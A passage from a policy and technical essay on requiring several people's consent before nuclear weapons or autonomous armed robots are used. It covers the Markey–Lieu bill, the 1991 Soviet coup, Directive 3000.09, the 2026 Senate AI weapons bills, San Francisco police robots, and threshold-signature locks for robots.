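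That definition is an important change from the 2019 bill, which counted a strike as first use unless the president determined that the enemy had struck first, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Sen Markey, Rep. Lieu Reintroduce Bill to Require Congressional Approval* (2019). A president could therefore have avoided the restriction by making that determination alone. The 2025 text assigns the determination to two other people, but its words "has been" leave some doubt about whether missiles in the air count as a strike.

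A lock on automated forces would need the same care. Any workable version would probably exempt a response to armed attack, so a leader who could declare an attack alone could also use the forces alone. This problem is harder to solve for domestic use, because officials can check radar and detonations to confirm a nuclear attack, but whether a crowd amounts to an insurrection is a matter of opinion.

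Blair saw another gap in the Markey–Lieu approach. A declared war can last for years, and a president might decide for bad reasons to use nuclear weapons late in the war. Requiring express authorization narrows the gap, but the bill sets no expiry date for an authorization.

The bill also changes only the legal authority to launch. It would make an unapproved first strike illegal and give officers a firm reason to refuse, but it would not change the codes or the hardware, and a missile that the government has already bought would still launch. Trump's attack on Iran in February 2026 suggests how little a legal condition can do by itself, since the forces carried out his order. In *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran*, Mascaro (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the president acted without Congress's approval and that many Democrats called the operation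 illegal because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to declare war.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that extra approvals would take too long. Betts and Waxman reply that their rule would not apply under enemy attack, and the advocates of congressional approval make the same exception. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* that if the government trusts its system to transfer launch authority quickly when a president dies, it should also trust the system to reach a few more officials for confirmation.

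Deterrence is a stronger objection to requiring a declaration of war than to requiring two signatures. American and NATO strategy has always kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, and a public vote in Congress would warn the enemy and might fail. Betts and Waxman would preserve the option for cases where sensible officials thought it necessary. A government has no comparable need to keep its own citizens uncertain about whether it will attack them, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to automated force at home.

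Lawyers disagree about whether Congress may impose such conditions. The Congressional Research Service describes sole authority as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief, whereas Markey's bill includes a finding that a first strike without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* calls the question unresolved. Betts and Waxman would prefer the executive branch to adopt their procedure voluntarily, but if Congress had to impose it, they would defend it as a way to ensure that the military properly carries out the president's commands. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks that Congress can only endorse such a change and that the administration has to make it. If so, a later administration could presumably reverse it.

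The main objection to relying on Betts and Waxman's two certifiers to restrain a would-be autocrat is that the president can dismiss them both. In October 1973, Nixon lost an attorney general and a deputy attorney general in one evening before a third official agreed to fire the Watergate prosecutor. Dismissals take time and attract attention, which offers some protection against an impulsive order. They are less of an obstacle to a leader who has planned for months and filled both posts with people likely to consent. The Union of Concerned Scientists would therefore give the certifying role to elected officials in the presidential line of succession, whom the president cannot fire for refusing.

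None of this is law. In 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first hearing on nuclear authority by either chamber's foreign relations committee since 1976. In mid-2026 the legislative trackers Congress Docket and WTFVote still listed the Senate and House versions of the Markey–Lieu bill in the committees where they were sent in January 2025. Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them. Another House bill, H.R. 8902, would only require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when war has not been declared.

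The war has made the issue more urgent. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) appealed to both lawmakers and senior officials. In practice, appealing to officials means hoping that one of them will act as Schlesinger did. In October, Common Dreams reported a similar appeal from more than 200 organizations (*200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, 2026).

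### Gorbachev's briefcase

The Soviet Union had several key-holders at the top, and in August 1991 some of its leaders turned against another.

Coup plotters cut off Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, while he was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. Three duty officers looked after his nuclear briefcase in a flat about 100 meters from his dacha. At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, their television and every line to Gorbachev and Moscow went dead. *Whose Nuclear Button?*, a Moscow Times article written the following year, describes what happened next, using testimony that Russia's public prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, had collected and published.

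Viktor Boldyrev, a duty officer at the General Staff in Moscow, noticed after 5 p.m. that he had lost contact with Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase. He asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. At 7:45 the next morning, someone told him that a landslide had caused the fault. He had heard about the coup on the radio and drew his own conclusions, but he didn't start trying to restore the connection until 8. At Foros, a KGB general ordered the briefcase officers to stay where they were and keep quiet, and the KGB kept their relief from entering the grounds. Gorbachev did not get his nuclear communications back until after he returned to Moscow in the early hours of August 22.

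Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov, who had joined the plot, held a second briefcase, and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, held the third. Moiseyev later told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was cut off, making all three briefcases useless, and that he had been in complete control of the arsenal. Stepankov concluded that the top generals of the army and the KGB had held control, and that a launch had not required the president's approval.

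### Could the generals have launched without him?

More specialized accounts support parts of this story and cast doubt on others. According to the newspaper, each of the three men could authorize a strike with his own briefcase, which would be a 1-of-3 threshold. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995), a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes something closer to 3-of-3. The president and the defense minister each sent half of a code. One device checked and combined the halves, a second added the input of the chief of the General Staff, and the complete permission code went to the commanders of the strategic forces. Launch crews then needed separate codes to unlock the weapons.

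Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, also thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly did not have sole authority, though there is no reliable information about exactly who had to take part. Blair (1992), in *Break-up of the U.S.S.R*, goes further. He writes that a launch required the unanimous consent of the president, the defense minister, the chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the nuclear forces, except in some extreme wartime conditions, and that no single person or organization could send all the codes. He judges that the system kept "strict negative control" throughout the coup, although the plotters had compromised and degraded it.

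These accounts are not fully independent, since De Andreis and Calogero take their description of the codes from a later book by Blair. Some details also favor Stepankov. Blair places the unlock codes with the General Staff, and De Andreis and Calogero think Moiseyev may have had access to all three briefcases for a day or two, which dividing them was meant to prevent. The briefcases were also meant for answering a surprise attack. If the Soviet leaders had planned to strike first, they would have moved to a command post that could issue permission codes without the briefcases.

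This evidence makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the generals could have launched without Gorbachev. After the coup, Moiseyev had good reason to present himself as the man who had kept the arsenal safe, and Boldyrev's calm may only mean that he did not expect a war that night. It is much clearer that Gorbachev could do nothing. None of these accounts describes the plotters trying to launch anything, so the coup never tested the locks against a determined attempt from the top. Blair doubts that any safeguard could reliably survive widespread collusion at that level.

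### What an authorizing code is worth

Gorbachev could not send his authorizing code in 1991 because he had no working line. Even with one, the code would not have worked if Moiseyev had changed the codes that the receiving equipment accepted. Withholding the code would not have stopped the General Staff if they could unlock the missiles another way. An authorizing code restrains other people only if the weapon cannot work without it, and the men Gorbachev needed to restrain controlled the communications and the enabling codes.

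The lesson applies to automated forces better than most nuclear history does, because it concerns a seizure of power by officials inside the state. If a president, a speaker and a judge hold the keys to the 3-of-3 lock, plotters who cut the speaker's telephone line would only disable the robots they want to use. But if army technicians can issue a replacement key, or switch the robots to an emergency mode that needs only two, cutting the line removes the one person who might have refused, even though the speaker, like Gorbachev, would still have a key and a title.

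Russia went back to the three briefcases after 1993. The procedure Podvig describes ties the joint decision to the machinery more closely than the American one does. In peacetime, the forces physically cannot carry out a launch order until the national leadership sends a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a launch order. The president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff probably have to agree on this command in a conference call. Podvig cautions that today's arrangements may differ in some respects. The president appoints the other two men, so the check is probably stronger against a sudden impulse than against a settled plan.

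For a short time after the Soviet Union broke up, more leaders formally had a say in nuclear use. In December 1991 the new states agreed that Russia's president would decide "in agreement with" the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which still had strategic missiles on their soil. Those leaders also asked for a key but did not get one. De Andreis and Calogero note that the three leaders could still have obstructed a launch by cruder means, such as having a truck parked on top of a silo.

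## What do today's rules require before armed machines are used at home?

The main American rule on armed machines is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Like some of the nuclear rules, it requires several people to agree, but they do so before the weapon enters service. After that, a commander can generally use it without getting their approval again.

The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon is fielded, or made available for operational use, it needs a second approval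 from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

All three officials must approve at each review, so one refusal stops the weapon. Consent can be required at four points: buying, deploying, starting a mission, and each use of force. The first review comes at buying, and the second somewhere between buying and deploying. The officials approve a type of weapon for service, but they do not approve decisions such as sending forty of them to a particular city.

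None of the three reviewers is independent of the executive. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, so the legislature has some say over who holds the posts, but the president can dismiss them afterward. Pressure from the White House would reach all three at once, which leaves the review open to the common-cause failure that multi-party authorization is supposed to avoid.

A weapon needs a new review if its software, missions, operating environment or intended targets come to differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. A robot approved for use against enemy vehicles and then adapted for crowds at home would presumably need one, but someone inside the department has to decide that the change is substantial.

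### What the review leaves out

A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If it has no fully autonomous mode, it needs no senior review. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example of a specific group, but a whole class of targets, such as one model of tank, does not count. By the same logic, "protesters" would be too general, but the people standing in one square tonight might be specific enough. If so, one officer could select all of them and the machines would still be semi-autonomous.

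The directive also exempts several defensive systems that fire at objects rather than people. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to a line of unarmed robots that pushes people out of a street. It binds only the Defense Department, so it would not apply to armed robots that belong to a police force or another federal department.

Where the review does apply, the deputy secretary of defense alone can waive it in cases of urgent military need, if any of the reviewing officials asks. The deputy secretary's signature then replaces three others. The directive does not define urgent military need.

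It is hard to say how the review works in practice or how often it has taken place. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Four years later, the publication found it still unclear whether any had. Either no program had met the conditions or the department had granted waivers.

A deeper limitation is that the directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a general deliberately sends a weapon against a crowd and it does what the general wants, the engagement is intended and falls outside that purpose. The reviewers check that a weapon stays within limits of time and place, resists tampering, has a test plan, and lets commanders and operators use "appropriate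 levels of human judgment". The lawyers who review it must consider domestic law as well as the law of war, but they review its purchase or modification, not individual missions.

Nuclear engineers built safety devices to prevent accidents and separate locks to prevent misuse. Directive 3000.09 is mostly meant to prevent accidents. Nobody designed it to restrain the leadership, so it would be unfair to fault it for not doing so.

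### Who can rescind it

The department wrote the directive and can withdraw it. A single official, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, approved the 2023 version. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this version is valid for at most ten years and criticized the department for keeping the waivers. Congress has required the defense secretary to report any change to the defense committees within 30 days, but the secretary does not need their consent.

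The president also faces few obstacles to ordering changes to the directive. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the president ordered the department, in a memorandum of June 5, 2026, to produce an updated directive within 90 days. That deadline fell in early September, so a newer version may differ from the 2023 text.

### The Senate bills of 2026

In May and June 2026, several senators introduced bills that would set legal limits on military AI. Some of the work had started earlier, and Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) linked it to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over access to the company's models. The bills differ a good deal, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them section by section.

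Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, covers command in the most detail. It would make one "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and give that person "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The designated commander is the highest-ranking commissioned officer with command authority over the weapon. A president is not a commissioned officer, so on a generous reading the bill would put at least one other person between the president and the machines. But the president can replace that officer, and nothing in the bill stops the officer from acting alone.

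The bill would also have the defense secretary write rules under which the chain of command for these weapons mirrors the chain for operations without them. A brigade of machines would then have captains and lieutenants if a brigade of soldiers does. This resembles Forethought's suggestion that many junior officers should each control a small group of weapons. However, the bill does not say that the machines must wait for those officers, so a captain could be in the chain of command but have no means of stopping the machines. Another section comes closer to banning a flattened chain of command. It forbids the use of AI to remove "a human" from the chain of decision-making for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. But a single obedient officer would probably satisfy this requirement, since it mentions only one human.

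Schiff's bill would bar the department from using AI to track the location of anyone in the United States without an individual court order or warrant, unless the Constitution or federal law otherwise required it. The restriction would still apply to the data if another agency received it. Officials would therefore generally need approval from a judge, who is outside the executive branch, before using AI to find a particular protester, but the bill contains no similar requirement before a machine uses force against that protester. The bill's exceptions may weaken even the surveillance rule, because they exempt unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons from the whole section on prohibited uses. Read literally, this exemption would cover surveillance drones.

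Schiff's bill keeps the directive's two reviews by three officials but removes the deputy secretary's power to waive them. The bill's exceptions for certain defensive systems apply without anyone's permission.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act relies almost entirely on prohibitions. It would forbid the military to use AI to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor or target people in the United States in certain ways, or to apply lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the last prohibition in "extraordinary circumstances", provided that the weapon made no more errors than trained human operators. That condition would be sensible for a missile defense system, but it would not stop a president who wanted to clear a public square, because a weapon that reliably hits the people it is directed to hit has a low error rate.

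The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, concentrates on testing and certification, with different degrees of human judgment for different levels of risk. The defense secretary could exempt a weapon from the legal and review requirements after finding it "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, if humans supervised it continuously and Congress, once notified of its intended use, did not object. Congress could block an exemption but would not have to approve it, so the exemption would take effect if Congress failed to object because it was in recess, badly informed or frightened.

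Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would limit AI in nuclear launches, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It would require a human to review uncertain or anomalous outputs. It would also let the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some high-consequence systems when immediate disclosure could endanger national security. According to Responsible Statecraft, the bill does not restrict semi-autonomous, non-lethal or "defensive" systems. These gaps are especially large for domestic use, because governments mostly use non-lethal weapons against crowds, and a leader facing an uprising will usually call the response defensive.

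Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, mainly covers the design and testing of weapons. Just Security says it comes closest to defining human control. Commanders or operators would have to understand the situation in which they use a weapon. The department would also have to keep records of targeting decisions, which could help a court afterward but would not stop a mission.

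### The defense authorization act

The bills matter mostly for what they contribute to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 in June. Its framework for autonomous weapons largely follows Coons and Reed and includes much of Kelly's bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, so the committee evidently did not mean to slow the military down.

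The draft repeats Slotkin's three prohibitions but omits her waiver, so its ban on autonomous lethal force without human judgment is stricter than hers. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. A separate section requires the defense secretary to issue regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command.

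The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Stassis, 2026, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*). This version would require less. One section orders the department to update Directive 3000.09 and lists subjects for the update to cover, including human responsibility, human intervention and the ability to audit a system. Another sets up a program for reporting AI incidents. The advocacy group ARI complained that the earlier House draft did not strengthen the requirements for human oversight. The House version would leave the rules themselves to the department, which could change them as easily as it can now.

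The two chambers have to agree on one text before it can go to the president. On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still asking Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to put strong guardrails into the act. In early December there was still no final text, and lawmakers were considering additions on another subject, the export of AI chips. If the Senate's provisions survive, a defense secretary could no longer abolish the review by withdrawing a directive, since only another act of Congress could do that. The president could still dismiss the officials who carry out the review.

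### How many people have to agree to a use of force?

The Senate committee's draft requires that "commanders and operators" be able to exercise ultimate human responsibility. It defines this as the ability of a commander *or* an operator to supervise the weapon, intervene, or end its use of force, so one person is enough. The directive is no stricter. It requires those who authorize or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law, but it doesn't require a second signature.

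The nearest thing to a two-person rule is a small provision in Schiff's bill. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time, place and target, it must stop until an operator and a commander have both evaluated the problem. The directive lets the engagement continue after further input from the operator alone. But under Schiff's provision, one of the two people normally takes orders from the other, and neither evaluation is required if the weapon stays within the limits the commander set.

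The bill also requires a review by the same single officer, the designated commander, before a weapon attacks new kinds of targets or works over a wider area. The actions that require this review include those "contravening applicable law", as if the review could make them acceptable, although another section forbids any military use of AI that breaks the law.

None of these provisions requires several people's consent to an ordinary use of force, partly because their drafters had foreign wars in mind. The drafters worried about machines killing civilians by mistake and officers trusting a machine's advice too readily, and a competent, accountable human is a reasonable remedy for both. Just Security points out that the bills are built around the law of armed conflict and largely ignore human rights law, which applies to force outside a war. Its example of such force is the American military's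 killing of more than 200 people at sea on suspicion of drug trafficking. Protests also normally take place outside any armed conflict, so the legal standards the bills describe most fully would not govern force against protesters. Other laws, chiefly the Insurrection Act, determine whether a president may send troops into a city at all.

### Police robots and elected boards

California goes further than the federal government in requiring police to get consent from outside the force. Under Assembly Bill 481, a 2021 state law, a local police or sheriff's department needs the approval of its governing body, usually an elected city council or county board, before it acquires military equipment. The body must adopt a policy on how the department may use the equipment, by ordinance at a public meeting. It may approve the equipment only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians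 as safe, and if the policy protects the public's rights. Each year the department reports on how it used the equipment, and the body then votes on whether to renew the policy.

The law's list of military equipment begins with unmanned, remotely piloted air and ground vehicles. A lawyer might argue that a robot that steers itself is not remotely piloted. The governing body can add such robots to the list, because the law lets it include any other equipment it thinks needs oversight.

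In 2022, while San Francisco was preparing its policy, Supervisor Aaron Peskin proposed a sentence prohibiting robots from using force against any person. The police department deleted it and asked for permission to use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was as good. The police had no armed robots and said they did not plan to put guns on their robots, but they wanted to be able to attach explosives, as Dallas police had done in 2016 to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

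On November 29, the Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. To reassure critics, it had added a condition that only the chief or one of a few top deputies could authorize a robot to use deadly force. This limited who could decide, but approval still required only one officer. This is a 1-of-n threshold, and adding names to the list makes approval easier. All of these officers belonged to the department that wanted to use the robot.

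The ordinance needed a second vote a week later. In between, residents protested, the story spread around the world, and several supervisors changed their minds. On December 6 the board prohibited the use of robots for deadly force and sent the question back to a committee. The delay between the votes was probably a stronger check than the senior officers' signatures would have been, because it gave people outside the police time to object.

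The San Francisco case applies only partly to automated forces. The city's robots were remote-controlled, so an officer would still have carried out each order, and the dispute was about rare emergencies, not the suppression of a crowd. The supervisors also approved a policy rather than each mission, so under the first version the police could have used a robot to kill someone without asking them. AB 481 does not require the robot itself to check for approval, so it would have worked even for a chief who broke the law by ignoring the policy. However, the supervisors did not owe their seats to the police chief and could refuse in public without immediately losing their jobs, a protection that the three officials who review weapons for the Pentagon lack.

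| Rule | Point of consent | Who consents | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Before development and before fielding | Three Defense Department officials each time | The deputy secretary can waive the review; the department can rewrite the directive |
| Schiff's bill | Before development and fielding; command of each engagement | The same officials; then one designated commander | No urgent-need waiver, but several built-in exceptions |
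| Slotkin's bill | Use of lethal autonomous force | No set number of people; requires appropriate human judgment | The defense secretary, in extraordinary circumstances |
| Coons–Reed bill | Exempting a weapon from review | The defense secretary, if Congress does not object | Congress, by changing the law |
| Senate committee's defense act | Before development and fielding; supervision in use | The directive's reviewers; then a commander or an operator | No waiver of the ban on lethal force without human judgment |
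| House defense act | Left to an updated directive | Left to the department | The department |
| California's AB 481 | Buying equipment and setting the policy for its use | The local governing body, by public vote | The governing body can revise its policy; the state can amend the law |
| San Francisco's first robot policy (reversed in December 2022) | Each use of deadly force | The chief or one of a few top deputies | The Board of Supervisors |

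## How can a machine be built to need several keys?

San Francisco's first robot policy named the officers who could approve deadly force, but the robot would have worked for whoever held the controls. A lock inside the machine has to verify that enough of the right people have agreed to a particular order. Cryptographers worked out the basic mathematics decades ago, and companies that look after cryptocurrency use some of it every day. Using it to restrain armed robots is still mostly at the design stage.

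### Sharing a secret

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need one lock for every possible group of five, because each group must lack a key that the other six scientists have. This requires 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

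Shamir turned the secret into a number and hid it in a curve. For a 2-of-3 threshold, a straight line is enough, because it takes two points to determine a line.

Suppose the secret is 13. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, much as a clock keeps only the remainder after division by 12. A dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and gets the line f(x) = 13 + 5x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and the three key-holders receive its values at 1, 2 and 3:

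- f(1) = 18, which leaves 1
- f(2) = 23, which leaves 6
- f(3) = 28, which leaves 11

If the first and third key-holders meet, they find that the value rises by 10 over two steps, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from x = 1 gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 13 modulo 17. The other two pairs get the same answer.

Working alone, the first key-holder knows only that the line passes through 1 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 1, and if it were 9, the slope would be 9. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible secrets, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. The split combinations on early nuclear weapons lacked this property.

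Shamir proved that this works for any threshold. A k-of-n scheme uses a random polynomial of degree k − 1, and k − 1 shares reveal nothing about the secret. Real systems replace 17 with a much larger prime, often about 78 digits long.

The dealer can also issue new shares without changing the secret. With a slope of 9, the shares become 5, 14 and 6. A thief who stole the first key-holder's old share and then the second's new one would calculate the wrong secret, 5. But two former key-holders who kept their old shares could still recover the real secret, 13. After an election that replaces several key-holders, the dealer therefore needs to choose a new secret to be safe.

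Shamir pointed out that people need not hold equal numbers of shares. In his example of a company that requires three shares to sign a check, the president gets three and can sign alone. A lock advertised as "3-of-n" could likewise give one leader sole authority, and outsiders could detect this only by inspecting how the dealer distributed the shares.

### The trouble with putting the key back together

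Shamir imagined that any three executives would insert their magnetic cards into the company's signing machine, which would rebuild the signature key, sign the check and destroy its copy of the key. The machine would contain no secret between uses, so he thought it needed no protection against inspection. It would still need protection against alteration, because someone could modify it to keep the key.

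This is a serious flaw for an armed force. Suppose the president, the speaker of parliament and a judge combine their shares on Monday so that robots can help in a flood. If the army's console keeps the rebuilt key, the army can sign an order on Tuesday to clear the square outside parliament, and any order after that, without the speaker's or the judge's consent.

Wang (2026), in *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths*, describes the same problem for digital assets, where whoever rebuilds a shared secret gains full and irrevocable access. Wang's design keeps a permission dormant until independent custodians release their parts of it, and revokes the permission by destroying one part. But this does not stop anyone who has already activated a permission, because that person now holds the underlying secret. The owner then has to move the assets to a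 new secret. For robots, that would mean replacing the key in every machine, and the army that had misused the old key would have to help.

Secret sharing is better suited to one-time tasks, such as recovering a backup after a fire. Repeated orders need a method for approving each order separately.

### Signing without a whole key

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The private key produces a signature for a message, and the public key lets anyone check that the signature fits the message but doesn't let them produce one. A robot needs only the public key to check orders, so an enemy who captures and dismantles it learns nothing that would help forge an order. This satisfies Bellovin's rule about keeping the vital secret out of the weapon.

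A *threshold signature* splits the private key into shares held by several people. *Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a scheme in which any large enough group of key-holders, but no smaller group, can jointly produce a valid signature. The key-holders never have to bring their shares together.

Using the numbers above, suppose the order is the number 3 and signing means multiplying it by the secret, 13. The correct signature is then 39, or 5 modulo 17. The first key-holder multiplies 3 by a share of 1 and gets 3. The second multiplies 3 by a share of 6 and gets 18, or 1 modulo 17. Twice the first share minus the second would give the secret (2 × 1 − 6 = −4, or 13 modulo 17). The same formula applied to the two partial signatures gives the correct signature, 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, without anyone calculating the secret.

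This toy scheme is useless as it stands, because anyone who sees the order 3 and the signature 5 can divide one by the other and get 13. Some real schemes multiply in a kind of arithmetic where division is believed to be impractically slow, and their security depends on that assumption.

Someone also has to create the shares. A trusted dealer is simplest, but the dealer sees the whole key. In *distributed key generation*, the key-holders together run a procedure that gives each of them a share without anyone ever having the whole key. Barbaraci and colleagues consider this more secure but more complex. Some schemes need several rounds of messages between the signers. Others need only one message from each signer, which would be easier for a judge who has to answer from home at night.

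These methods are in real use. Commercial products use threshold cryptography to protect cryptocurrency wallets, and NIST, the US standards institute, is standardizing it.

A simpler alternative is to give each key-holder an ordinary signing key and have the robot count the valid signatures. Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, separates two questions that threshold signatures combine: who approved, and whether enough people approved. Counting separate signatures establishes both and leaves a record of who signed. However, a stolen signing key stays dangerous until someone replaces the matching public key in every machine that uses it.

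Separate signatures look like the better starting point for automated forces, because a court or a newspaper would later want to know which officials approved an order, and a single joint signature might not show that. Porechna proposes requiring both ordinary signatures, which identify the approvers, and a joint "seal" made from Shamir shares, which a thief with only the signing keys could not produce.

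Some cryptocurrency custodians already run a system close to the plain version. A rule engine checks each approver's signature on a transaction, and once enough have signed, a hardened device signs the transaction with a master key. But a robot lock would lack one protection that cryptocurrency has. Other people's computers must accept the signature before cryptocurrency can move, so a thief can't get around that check by stealing the owner's equipment. A robot checks the signatures itself, in a depot that belongs to the army the lock is meant to restrain.

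### An order, from draft to depot

Suppose a storm has damaged the electricity grid, and the president wants robots to guard a power station. The robots have a 3-of-3 lock, with keys held by the president, the speaker and a judge. The draft order reads:

- **Number:** 2114, valid once
- **Units:** ground robots 301 to 340
- **Place:** within 600 meters of the Northgate power station
- **Force:** may block entrances and carry loads; weapons stay locked
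- **Time:** 18:00 on March 3 to 06:00 on March 4

A computer reduces this text to a short fingerprint called a *hash*. Changing 600 meters to 6,000 would produce a different hash, so signatures on the first text would not be valid for the second. Porechna's design uses this method to tie each approval to one exact operation, the policy that applies, and a number that works only once.

The three key-holders read the order and sign its hash. They need devices they can trust, because a tampered device could show them an order for the power station while signing one for the square. It would be unwise to let the army supply the devices.

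The signed order can then travel over any network, including the army's own. Whoever carries it can delay or lose it but can't alter it without invalidating the signatures. When robot 301 receives the order, it checks that all three signatures are valid and come from different key-holders. It also checks that its own number is on the list, that it hasn't already used order 2114, and that its clock and position are within the limits. The lock connects power to the motors only if all these checks pass. This last step enables the mission, which the officials had already authorized by signing the order.

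Listing the units in an order prevents a commander from reusing it on other robots. A robot that has been out of contact has no record of which orders others have already used, so it might otherwise accept an old one. If the order names robots 301 to 340, robot 512 will reject it.

At midnight a colonel tells the forty robots to go to the square, four kilometers away. The colonel's password is genuine and an order is in force. Many computer systems would check nothing else. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, point out that existing mechanisms establish identity and delegate authority, but don't by themselves give cryptographic proof that a specific request fits the policy in its context. A robot lock has to check every task against the policy. The square is outside the permitted area, so the robots don't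 move.

Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. A serial number is simple to check, and a lock can stop a gun from firing by keeping its firing circuit open. Limits on time and place depend on the robot's clock and navigation. If an army technician can set the clock back, the order never expires, and a false satellite signal could make a robot in the square register its location as the power station. The limit on force without weapons is the hardest to enforce because it depends on the software's judgment.

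In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement for military machines. Before launch, the machine loads the mission plan as a set of rules that fix the area, period and classes of target. Dedicated hardware applies these rules even when the machine has no link to its commander. For chosen types of engagement, a commander and a legal officer must each approve through separately administered systems.

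This is a 2-of-2 rule that the weapon itself would check, which goes further than anything in Directive 3000.09 or the Senate bills. But both approvers would normally belong to the same military, and the design is mainly meant to keep machines within the law of war and their commanders' intent. It is also only a design, though a provisional patent application covers the hardware part. The paper acknowledges that rules written in advance do not cover what their drafters forgot. For example, if Northgate's power station stood beside the square, order 2114 would let the robots block the streets around a protest.

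### When permission runs out

Permission can end when a key-holder withdraws it, which requires a message to reach the machine, or when it expires, which does not. In the design by Blycha and colleagues, a withdrawal stops the machine as soon as the message arrives, and the expiry time limits how long a machine that missed the message can keep operating.

A machine that needs renewed approval and a machine that runs until someone vetoes it behave very differently when something goes wrong:

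| Event | Stops unless approval is renewed | Runs until vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy jams the radio | Stops when the current permission expires | Carries on |
| The speaker withdraws consent | Stops when the message arrives, or at expiry | Stops only if the message arrives |
| Plotters cut the speaker's line | Stops at expiry | Carries on, and no veto arrives |
| A commander disconnects the receivers | Stops at expiry | Carries on |
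| The speaker falls ill | Stops at expiry unless a deputy can sign | Carries on |

Requiring permissions to be renewed is safer for use against citizens because the machines stop when no approval arrives, which is also why required approval is safer than an off-switch. In a foreign war, an enemy could exploit this by jamming the radio until permissions expired. This is one reason to apply the lock only inside the country, although the machine then needs a trustworthy way to determine its location.

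The length of each permission determines how often key-holders must sign and how long a mistaken permission can last. If fifty missions each need renewal every hour, every key-holder has to sign 1,200 times a day. Twelve-hour permissions reduce that to 100, but robots can clear a square in much less than twelve hours. A speaker who realized the mistake at once might still be too late to stop them unless a withdrawal of permission reached the robots.

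Automating the renewals would reduce the speaker's power to a veto, because the robots would continue unless the speaker acted to stop them. Designers will be tempted to do this anyway. The speaker would approve a mission once, and a computer in the speaker's office would keep sending one-hour permissions until the speaker pressed a button. If plotters cut the office's line, the robots would still stop within the hour, but if they arrested the speaker and left the computer running, the robots would carry on.

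"Stop" also needs a definition. A drone can't simply switch off over a crowd, and a robot carrying an injured person shouldn't freeze in a burning building. The design by Blycha and colleagues can gradually narrow what a machine may do before it loses all authority. A ground robot, for example, might be allowed only to lock its weapon, put down its load and return to the depot. The list of allowed actions has to be short, because every action still allowed without permission is an exception to the lock. An exception for self-defense would be especially risky, since a commander could drive the robots into a crowd just before their permission expired.

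### Who can change the lock

When a robot starts up, it first runs a small program fixed in one of its chips. This program uses a stored public key to check the signature on the next piece of software, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the program that reads orders. The hardware and master key at the start of this chain are the *root of trust*. They determine which software, and therefore which orders, the machine accepts.

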